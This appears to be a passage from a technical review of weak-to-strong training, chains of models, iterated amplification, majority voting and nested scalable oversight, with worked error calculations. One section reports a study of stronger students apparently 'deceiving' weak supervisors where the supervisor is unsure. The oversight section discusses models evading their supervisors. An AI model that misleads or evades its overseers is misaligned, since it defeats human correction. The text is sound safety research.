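Burns and colleagues tested a chain by placing two models of intermediate size between the weak chess teacher and the largest student. Accuracy kept rising as the gap between teacher and student widened, whereas it had levelled off without the intermediate models, and the largest students gained most. In preliminary experiments, the same procedure improved results only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

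Their explanation is that small steps help where recovery gets worse as the gap widens. Recovery did get worse in chess, but on the other two tasks it stayed roughly constant or improved, so there was little reason to divide the step.

A simple calculation suggests that this condition is slightly too strict. Suppose four models of increasing size score 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent when trained on true labels, and the smallest one is the teacher. The largest student then scores as follows:

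| Recovery when the student is one size larger | Recovery when it is three sizes larger | Trained directly | Trained through the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 63% | 83.8% |
| 60% | 60% | 78% | 83.8% |
| 40% | 60% | 78% | 78.2% |
| 20% | 60% | 78% | 70.5% |

The chain wins even when recovery is the same for both gaps, because each student recovers part of what its teacher missed. The direct route is better only if recovery rises enough with the gap. If p is the recovery per step and the ceiling rises by c points each time, a student's shortfall from its own ceiling follows

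next shortfall = (1 − p)·(shortfall + c)

This is the error recursion with a = 1 − p, so any positive recovery puts a below 1. With p = 60 percent and c = 10, the shortfall settles at 6.7 points. With p = 10 percent, the chain would keep falling further behind what its models could do, and the shortfall would settle only at 90 points.

The calculation assumes that an intermediate student teaches as well as any other model with the same accuracy. That may be wrong, because the student has inherited some of its mistakes, and those may be easier for the next student to learn. This could be why the chain did not help on reward modelling, or the gain may have been too small to notice. At a constant recovery of 10 percent, the chain in this example would beat direct training by only 2.6 points.

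### Hardening the student's own answers

A change to the loss helped far more than intermediate models on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues trained each student towards a mixture of the teacher's soft label and the student's own current answer, turned into a hard label:

target = (1 − α)·(teacher's probability) + α·(student's hard answer)

Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 30 percent chance of being true and the student gives it 80 percent, so the student's hard answer is 1. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and training makes the student slightly more confident in its disagreement. Under the ordinary loss, the target would be 0.3. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn the task from the teacher.

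Hardening removes only the student's uncertainty, so the teacher's uncertainty stays in the target, unlike in the gradual chain. The method is therefore a form of self-training within a single step. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median recovery rose from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The students also reproduced fewer of the teacher's mistakes. For small students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

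A student that trains on its own answers could come to give the same answer to everything, as happened with the maths models that were rewarded for agreeing with themselves. To guard against this, Burns and colleagues set the cut-off for a positive answer so that exactly half of each batch counts as positive. This method only works when the class proportions are known and there are few classes, so it suits yes-or-no questions much better than free text.

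### Mistakes that travel with the style

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) built a chain of models for free-text answers. A weak model answered questions in the style of a pirate, GPT-3.5-Turbo trained on its answers, and GPT-4o-mini trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers. The aim was to pass on the style without the weak model's factual errors. Falcon-7B, for example, said that John Wayne, rather than Paul Newman, played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*.

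They compared this chain with label refinement. In refinement, the strong model sees a few of the weak model's answers in its prompt, writes its own answers to the remaining questions in the same manner, and then trains on those. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the final answers from 1 to 10. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4o-mini scored:

| Weak teacher | Content, chain | Content, refinement | Style, chain | Style, refinement |
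|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.8 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 5.3 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.1 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Falcon 7B | 2.9 | 7.6 | 4.5 | 5.7 |

The chain passed on the style about as well as refinement did, but the content was much worse. Somerstep and colleagues say the intermediate model protected somewhat against lost accuracy, but not enough. They also approximated the confidence loss by giving each training question two answers, one from the teacher and one from the student. This kept the content accurate (6.1 to 7.9) but weakened the style (2.4 to 5.7).

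Their theory predicts this tradeoff. They treat fine-tuning as a compromise between the weak labels, which have the right style but the wrong facts, and the untuned strong model, for which the reverse is true. If each has a squared error of 1, no compromise between them brings the error below 0.5, even with unlimited data.

Refinement also has a limit. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues model a language model as a mixture of ways of answering, and assume that alignment changes only how often the model uses each one. During refinement, the strong model has to infer from the examples in its prompt which one to use. If it recognizes the pirate style 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the refined labels are in some other style, and refining more questions does not change that share.

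They prove that weak training and refinement both keep an error that more data cannot remove. An idealized procedure that uses deconvolution to undo this kind of mixing has no such error, but they warn that it may not be practical. The theorem covers only a single step. In a chain, an error of this kind would be part of the fresh error b at every link, so the chain could not reach zero error even if each student corrected much of the error it inherited.

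Other theories are more favourable to training on weak labels. Somerstep and colleagues mention one that, like the expansion argument, relies on how the strong model behaves on neighbouring examples. These theories make different assumptions from theirs about the weak teacher's mistakes. In the pirate experiment, the student could easily learn the teacher's mistakes along with the style.

### Mistakes where the teacher is unsure

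A student's overall accuracy does not show where its mistakes lie. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained strong models on a weak model's judgements of which answers were harmless, and in some runs added a competing goal, such as helpfulness. They then took the test examples that a student got right without the competing goal but wrong with it. Their "deception score" is the share of these examples that a strong model trained on true labels judges correctly with at least 75 percent confidence, but the weak teacher does not. If there are 200 such examples and 80 of them meet this condition, the score is 0.4.

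With GPT-2 and OPT models as reward models, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the weakest teacher. The scores rose as the capability gap between teacher and student widened. Part of that rise is automatic, because a stronger model is confident about more of the examples that the teacher is unsure of. But Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than this set of examples did, and concluded that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

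The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because the score records where mistakes fall but not what causes them. The teacher's labels are least reliable where the teacher is unsure, so the student learns least from them there. A competing goal could then change those answers first, even if the student isn't acting strategically. The practical problem is the same either way, because a supervisor is least able to notice mistakes where it is unsure.

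Adding an intermediate model reduced the problem to a limited extent, raising accuracy and lowering the deception score. Yang and colleagues fixed Mistral-7B as the final student and tried each model between it and the weak teacher in turn as the only intermediate step. The intermediate model may have helped because it is confident about some examples that the weak teacher was unsure of.

Training only on labels that were correct and confident did not lower the score. This is understandable because such a filter removes nearly all the examples the teacher is unsure about, so the student gets no guidance in the region that the score measures.

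### A filter at every link

The most successful of these chains also filters its labels, but it uses true labels to learn which ones to keep. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict whether a teacher's answer is right, using the teacher's internal activations at the last word of that answer. The student then trains only on the answers with the highest predicted chance of being right, which came to 50,000 puzzles per student in the chess experiments.

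The chain ran from Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, up to Qwen3-14B. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles each student solved.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered labels, directly from the 0.6B model | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Unfiltered labels, chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Filtered labels, directly from the 0.6B model | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
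| Filtered labels, directly from the 8B model | | | 46.1 |
| Filtered labels, chain | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| True labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

For the largest student, filtering alone added 6.0 points. The chain added another 4.1 points with the filter but only 1.0 without it. About half of those 4.1 points came from using a larger teacher, since training directly on filtered labels from the 8B model reached 46.1. The other 2.1 came from the training the 8B teacher had received earlier in the chain.

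The student that beat the one trained on true labels had also trained on different puzzles. The filter tends to keep easier puzzles, while the puzzles with true labels were chosen at random. To check whether this mattered, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles that the filter had chosen from the 0.6B model's answers and replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions. The 14B student then scored 43.6, almost the same as its 44.1 with the teacher's moves, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. Difficulty alone did not explain the advantage, because an unfiltered set with the same spread of difficulty gave that student only 35.9.

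Confidence was a less reliable filter. Choosing the answers to which the teacher gave the highest probability worked well for the 4B student (36.9), but the 14B student scored 37.5, slightly lower than with no filtering. Burns and colleagues had also found that confidence thresholds helped only when the weak labels were very poor, at around 60 percent accuracy.

This chain needs true labels in two places. The filter learns from labelled puzzles, and the weak teachers first trained briefly on 10,000 of them so that they would write valid moves. The chain is therefore closer to one with an outside check than to gradual self-training. The filter also has to be trained on a similar task. A filter trained on chess ranked correct answers to multiple-choice questions above wrong ones only 56 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

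Filtering also requires more puzzles when the teacher is weak. The 0.6B model solved only 6.9 percent of the puzzles, yet 95 percent of the labels that passed the filter were right. To yield the number of correct labels that passed, the original pool must have contained at least about 700,000 puzzles.

### Correction or prior knowledge

A student can beat its teacher because training cancels out some of the teacher's mistakes, or because the student could already do much of the task. Performance gap recovered does not separate these two causes. On five sets of multiple-choice questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues' weak teacher averaged 52.6 percent. Qwen3-14B reached 86.0 percent after training on the teacher's unfiltered labels and 87.0 percent after training on true labels, so it recovered 97 percent of the gap. But it scored 79.4 percent before any training, which already amounts to recovering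 78 percent of the gap.

Somerstep and colleagues therefore argue that a student should have to beat both its teacher and its own untuned version. Some apparent successes fail this test. When they trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on weak models' solutions to maths problems, it often became much worse than before. Burns and colleagues report that some of their chess students, trained by much weaker teachers, solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without fine-tuning. Those models' pretraining data had included games by strong players.

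The chess results from the Qwen3 models strongly suggest that the student relied on prior knowledge. Qwen3-14B trained on the 0.6B model's unfiltered answers, about 93 percent of which were wrong, and still solved 38.1 percent of the puzzles, within two percentage points of its score with true labels. It can hardly have learned from those answers which moves were good, but they did show it how to write down a move, which the untuned models often failed to do. If the wrong moves had little in common, they would not have biased the student toward any particular kind of mistake.

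In a control from the same experiments, the student started from the same pretrained model as its teacher. A second copy of the pretrained 0.6B model, trained on the 0.6B teacher's unfiltered labels, solved 10.6 percent of the puzzles, 3.7 points more than the teacher. With OLMo2-1B, from another model family, the gain was 6.2 points. These gains cannot come from the student being a stronger model. They may come from correcting some of the teacher's mistakes, and may also come from more training, since the student trained on 50,000 puzzles and the teacher on 10,000. Both gains are much smaller than the 31 points by which Qwen3-14B beat the same 0.6B teacher.

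The unfiltered chain added so little because direct training had already recovered about 95 percent of the gap, leaving almost no room for the intermediate models to improve the result. The OLMo2 family would have been a harder test, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a chain only for Qwen3. The OLMo2 teacher solved 28.5 percent of the puzzles, and the 13B student reached only 38.3 percent with unfiltered labels and 41.5 percent with filtered ones, compared with 54.5 percent with true labels.

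If these results depend mostly on prior knowledge, they may not extend to systems that surpass people. Burns and colleagues point out that their models had been trained on a great deal of text by people who were good at the tasks, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to draw out. On many of the language tasks, prompting their largest models with five correctly answered examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them. The training text would contain no examples of superhuman abilities.

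They therefore ran a test with images, in which the students had never seen a class label before the weak teacher supplied one. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were networks pretrained on unlabelled pictures. The students still clearly outperformed AlexNet. So a student's prior knowledge need not include the answers, as long as pretraining has produced features that separate the classes.

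## Error in schemes that amplify the supervisor

In gradual self-training, and in chains of ever larger models, each teacher labels its student's data without help. Amplification makes the teacher more capable before it labels the data. The teacher splits a hard question into easier ones, passes those to copies of a model, and combines the answers into a better label than one copy could give. The best-known version is iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) introduced in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks too hard for a person to do or even judge.

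### One round of iterated amplification

The method needs an expert H, ideally a person, and a model X that at first answers at random. H and several copies of X together form the amplified supervisor. Because H's time is expensive, a second model, H′, learns to stand in for H. Four processes run side by side:

1. H answers some questions with X's help, and the system records H's sub-questions and final answers.
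2. H′ trains on these records to split questions and combine answers as H does.
3. H′ answers many more questions, again with X's help.
4. X trains to give those final answers directly, without the sub-questions. This step is known as distillation.

One test task gives X a rule for shuffling 64 items and asks where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. H can look up the result of a single shuffle, and at the start can manage only two or three shuffles, which need no help from X. Later, to answer a question about 16 shuffles, H asks X where the item is after eight, then where an item starting from that position would be after eight more. X trains on such answers until it can handle 16 shuffles in one step, and H can then use it for 32.

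### Where error enters

H may choose bad sub-questions or combine the answers badly, and H′ may imitate H badly. X may get a sub-answer wrong or fail to reproduce the amplified answers during distillation.

If a question needs m sub-answers and X gets each one wrong with a small probability e, the error at the next level of difficulty is about

m·e + b

where b covers the mistakes in splitting, combining and distillation. This is the error recursion with a = m. In the shuffling task m is 2, so with b = 0.1 percent the error would rise from 0.1 percent for two or three shuffles to 0.3, 0.7, 1.5 and then 3.1 percent for 32 or more. The training curves in the 2018 paper show the same ordering. At each level, the amplified supervisor was slightly less accurate than X was one level below, and X was always less accurate than the supervisor it imitated.

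Error growth is less dangerous here than in gradual self-training, because X keeps practising easy questions while it learns hard ones. The system uses each answer about ten times, then discards it and generates new ones with the improved X, so a mistake in an early label need not last. H's method of splitting questions is also correct at every level, and it leads back to facts that H can look up. In a gradual chain, the teacher has no comparable rule for deriving the labels in one domain from those in the last.

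Christiano and colleagues tested five algorithmic tasks, including finding the shortest path through a network and evaluating a long list of formulas. X learned all five almost as quickly as a model trained on true answers, but used about twice the computation per question. Training on true answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H. The system made the problems larger whenever X matched at least 85 percent of its own supervisor's answers, so this decision required no true answers either.

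But H was a different short program for each task, and it never split a question wrongly. Some of these programs also caught X's mistakes. In the shortest-path task, the program obtained two candidates for the first stop, looked up whether each was next to the starting point, and rejected any that was not. The experiments therefore tested the other two sources of error under favourable conditions and left open whether people can split real problems well.

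### What splitting gains and loses

Splitting a task raises m in the formula m·e, but it can still lower the total error because each question is easier and so has a smaller e. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat a task as a choice among many possible answers and find that a language model's error grows as a power of the number of answers. If, for illustration, each option added 0.01 percentage points of error, one choice among 4,096 answers would go wrong 41 percent of the time. Two successive choices among 64 options also pick out one of 4,096 answers, but would go wrong only 1.3 percent of the time. Six choices among four options would go wrong 0.24 percent of the time, and twelve choices between two options would do no better. Nadgir and colleagues prove that there is a best depth, beyond which more splitting cannot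 lower the error, and that splitting raises the error if each choice has fewer options than a critical number.

Their analysis assumes that the pieces add up to the original task. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) studied a case where they do not. A fixed rule cut each novel into about 200 passages. A version of GPT-3 summarized every passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at individual steps. Each step took them less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarize a whole book.

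Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, a score that some human summaries also received, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than human ones. Whole-book summaries also scored clearly lower than the summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that built up from level to level. The raters judged each summary only against the text that the model had received, which at the higher levels consisted of other summaries, so a mistake made at a lower level counted as fact. Raters could have caught some of these mistakes by consulting the book, but the models of the time could not take in enough text to do the same.

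Some errors came from splitting the book. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. The final summary can also leave out a resentment that builds through many small remarks, because no single remark is important enough to include in a chapter summary. Each summary may then be a fair account of its input, so e is close to zero, even though the final summary misses the point of the book.

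The input to the higher levels also shifted, because each round of training changed the summaries that the model wrote at the level below. More training on passages usually improved the summaries one level above, but training on the whole tree brought no gain over training on the first group of passages and their combined summary. The project did not include distillation, so no model learned to summarize a book directly.

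### Voting against multiplication

The standard defence against multiplying errors is to repeat the work. A majority of three independent attempts is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

Taking the majority answer from three independent attempts reduces an error rate of 10 percent to 2.8 percent. Taking the majority of three such majorities reduces it to 0.23 percent, but requires nine attempts.

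Suppose that each round of amplification needs m correct sub-answers, and that the supervisor makes three independent attempts at the whole task and takes the majority. Each attempt fails with probability of about me, so the majority fails with probability of about 3m²e². The chain corrects itself if this is less than the error it started with:

3m²e² < e, so e < 1/(3m²)

With five sub-answers the threshold is about 1.3 percent. The table uses the exact formulas and leaves out every other source of error.

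| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 1% | 4.9% | 22% | 72% | 99.8% |
| Majority of three | 1% | 0.70% | 0.35% | 0.09% | 0.006% |
| Majority of three | 2% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 9.6% | 35% |

Unlike the factor a in earlier examples, the factor here depends on the error itself. It is about 3m²e, so once the error starts to fall or grow, it does so faster and faster.

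The supervisor can also vote on each sub-answer before combining them. This takes the same 15 calls to the model, but the error after the first round is only about 3me², and the threshold rises to 1/(3m), or 6.7 percent. However, the vote no longer catches errors made in combining the sub-answers.

Distillation narrows the margin further. If it adds an error b after every vote, the error rate e can settle only if 3m²e² + b = e has a solution, so b must be at most 1/(12m²). For five sub-answers (m = 5), that limit is 0.33 percent. With b = 0.2 percent, a chain that starts with an error rate below about 1.1 percent settles at 0.25 percent. With b = 0.4 percent, every chain eventually fails, however accurate its first model. A student may also remove scattered label errors during distillation, as the expansion argument allows, in which case b would overstate the damage.

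The vote can go wrong as well. Evans and Schulman (2003) recount John von Neumann's analysis of computers built from unreliable parts, in which the component that takes the majority sometimes gives the wrong output. If that component errs with probability u, the result is wrong with probability

(1 − u)·V + u·(1 − V), where V = 3e² − 2e³

When u is 1/6 or more, the result of a vote is less reliable than the inputs for any e below one half. When u is 1 percent, repeated voting cannot bring the error below about 1 percent. These limits matter if a learned model such as H′ judges which answers agree, and much less if a simple program counts identical answers.

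Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took splitting and voting to an extreme. Their system gives each step of a task to a separate call to a language model and samples answers until one leads all the others by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and faces a single rival, it wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance that all T steps succeed is this probability raised to the power T. For a million steps and p = 99 percent, a lead of three votes gives a 36 percent chance of a perfect run, and a lead of four gives 99 percent. If p is only 90 percent, a lead of eight gives 98 percent. The required lead grows with the logarithm of T, so a much longer chain needs only slightly more votes per step.

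The test used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, made every move correctly when an answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted. The system discarded overlong or badly formatted answers, since these suggested that the model had become confused. The prompt contained a correct strategy for the whole puzzle, so the model only had to carry it out. No model learned from the results, so the experiment did not test distillation.

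### When every attempt makes the same mistake

All of this arithmetic assumes that mistakes are independent. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of votes grows, the majority settles on the answer the model is most likely to give, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60 percent. A majority of three votes is right 35 percent of the time. If voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the result is right 23 percent of the time, and with a required lead of ten, 1.7 percent.

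Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces must swap places. They again put the strategy in the prompt and gave each move to a separate call. Most moves had almost no errors, but on a few hard ones the model was wrong more than half the time. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the following shares of puzzles, in percent:

| Pieces of each colour | One call per move | With voting | With lookahead |
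|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| 12 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 76 |

The lookahead method starts with a vote that takes little compute. If the votes disagree, the model predicts the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, and a second vote counts what these longer predictions imply for the current move. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model can then use to revise it. The method thus corrected shared mistakes by restoring context that strict splitting had removed. It still accepts a mistake at once if all the first votes agree on it.

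Shared mistakes also change the threshold. Suppose a fraction c of the wrong answers are mistakes that all three attempts make. The vote cannot remove these, so it leaves an error of at least c·me, and the factor a is at least cm. With five sub-answers, the chain cannot correct itself if more than 20 percent of its mistakes are shared, no matter how small e is. If all three attempts put the same sub-questions to a model that always gives the same answers, c is 1 and the vote removes no errors.

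Adding voters does not eliminate error when their mistakes are correlated. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error rate of an infinitely large committee whose members share a common influence. If each member is wrong 10 percent of the time and the correlation is 0.5, the committee is wrong 3.5 percent of the time, which is worse than three independent voters of the same accuracy. As the correlation approaches 1, the committee's error rate rises toward 10 percent.

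Using different models might help, but measurements disagree on how much. In Checkers Jumping, the models that Pushkin and Abbé compared mostly failed on different moves. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) reports that pairs of models agreed on an error 42 to 44 percent of the time, 10 to 12 points above chance, and that models of different lineages agreed no less often than related ones. The overlap was much higher in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent on that test and the best single model scored 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

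### Reliability amplification

Christiano described the general problem in 2016. Amplification raises capability but multiplies the chance of failure, so it must be paired with a procedure that turns a model that usually behaves well into one that fails much less often. Christiano calls this procedure reliability amplification. It has to work for open-ended decisions, where good answers rarely match word for word.

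The proposed scheme draws three copies of the model, which discuss the decision and each suggest an action. Each copy then approves any suggestions it finds acceptable, and the group takes the action with the most approvals. If each copy is bad with a small probability e, the probability that two or more are bad is about 3e², which is small enough to neglect. A single bad copy is more likely, with probability about 3e. Choosing at random among the three suggestions would then select the bad copy's a third of the time, so the overall failure rate would still be about e. The scheme improves on this only to the extent that the two good copies can recognize each other's suggestions as good.

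If they reduced the bad copy's chance of winning from a third to a tenth, one vote would cut the failure rate by a factor of 3.3. A round of amplification with five sub-answers multiplies the failure rate by 5, so each round would need two votes to offset it. Voting also reduces capability, because the copies spend time arguing that they could have spent on the task. The scheme makes progress only if the two votes reduce capability by less than the round of amplification adds. Christiano considered this plausible but far from certain.

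Christiano acknowledges further difficulties with open-ended decisions. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies with good answers cannot agree on one, voting cannot bring the failure rate below 1 percent. In a long task, the group may adopt one copy's first move without knowing the plan behind it, and the others cannot take over if that copy later fails. The copies therefore have to agree on a plan that any of them could continue. They must also be about equally capable, since a bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could persuade them.

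One objection is that the scheme assumes failures are random. If a question misleads nearly every copy, voting makes failure more certain. Christiano replies that making such questions harder to find is a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. The hard moves in Checkers Jumping suggest that this problem can arise even in simple tasks where no one is looking for weak points.

Copies would also probably not stay independent. Voting among Lee and colleagues' five arithmetic networks became less effective after the networks trained on the same self-generated labels, and distillation likewise trains every new copy on the same amplified answers.

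Critics also doubt that combining good agents produces a good system. Many well-meaning workers who each see only a fragment of a problem could carry out a harmful plan that none of them understands. Christiano agrees that good agents don't guarantee a good system, and aims to combine weak agents in ways that add capability without adding a harmful search for solutions. Christiano thinks experiments are needed to find out whether hard problems can be split that way.

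Distillation raises a similar worry, because a student may differ from its supervisor in ways that people cannot detect. Christiano accepts that the plan cannot depend on perfect imitation. Instead, the amplified supervisor, which is more capable than the student, would inspect the student's reasoning, and developers would search for inputs on which the student fails. Christiano regards both as hard.

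### How many levels of supervisors

In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats each step as a game that the supervisor must win, and multiplies the chances of winning over all T steps.

They measure ability in Elo points, the scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means winning ten games out of eleven. Let D be the total gap in general ability between the first supervisor and the final system. Let A be the supervisor's advantage when both sides have the same general ability, for instance because mistakes are easier to spot than to hide. If skill at the game rises point for point with general ability on both sides, their formula simplifies to

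success = (1 + 10^((D/T − A)/400))^(−T)

More steps make the gap at each step, D/T, smaller but add another chance to fail. For a total gap of 800 points, the chance that every step succeeds is:

| Supervisor's advantage | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 400 points | 9.1% | 25% | 33% | 33% | 23% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 88% | 85% |

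With no advantage, one step is best, because even a tiny step succeeds only half the time. As the advantage grows, the best number of steps approaches D·ln(10)/400, which is 4.6 here. The multiplicative bound for gradual self-training involves a similar tradeoff.

Engels and colleagues then estimated the advantage and the slopes from games between real language models. For a total gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, they predict success rates of 51.7 percent for a debate in front of a weaker judge and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent for three other games. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. The predicted rates are lower for stronger systems.

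The product treats the steps as independent, but the experiments tested only single steps. In a real chain, a model that evaded its supervisor might supervise the next model less strictly, and a good model might make later steps safer. The formula also leaves out error correction. If three supervisors with independent mistakes voted at each of the five steps in the bottom row, success would rise from 88 to 99 percent. In the top row, voting would lower the success rate because each supervisor is wrong more than half the time.

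### Gradual self-training and amplification compared

Both methods extend supervision to cases the first supervisor could not handle directly, but they use different information and are prone to different errors.

| | Gradual self-training | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new information | Unlabelled data from the next domain | The expert's way of splitting questions and combining answers, and any facts the expert can look up |
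| What bounds a step | The shift must be smaller than the margin, 1/R | The current model must answer the sub-questions reliably; with a majority of three whole attempts, its error must be below about 1/(3m²) |
| Errors that persist | Wrong labels shared by a whole neighbourhood of similar examples | Mistakes that all attempts share, and meaning that is lost when the task is split |
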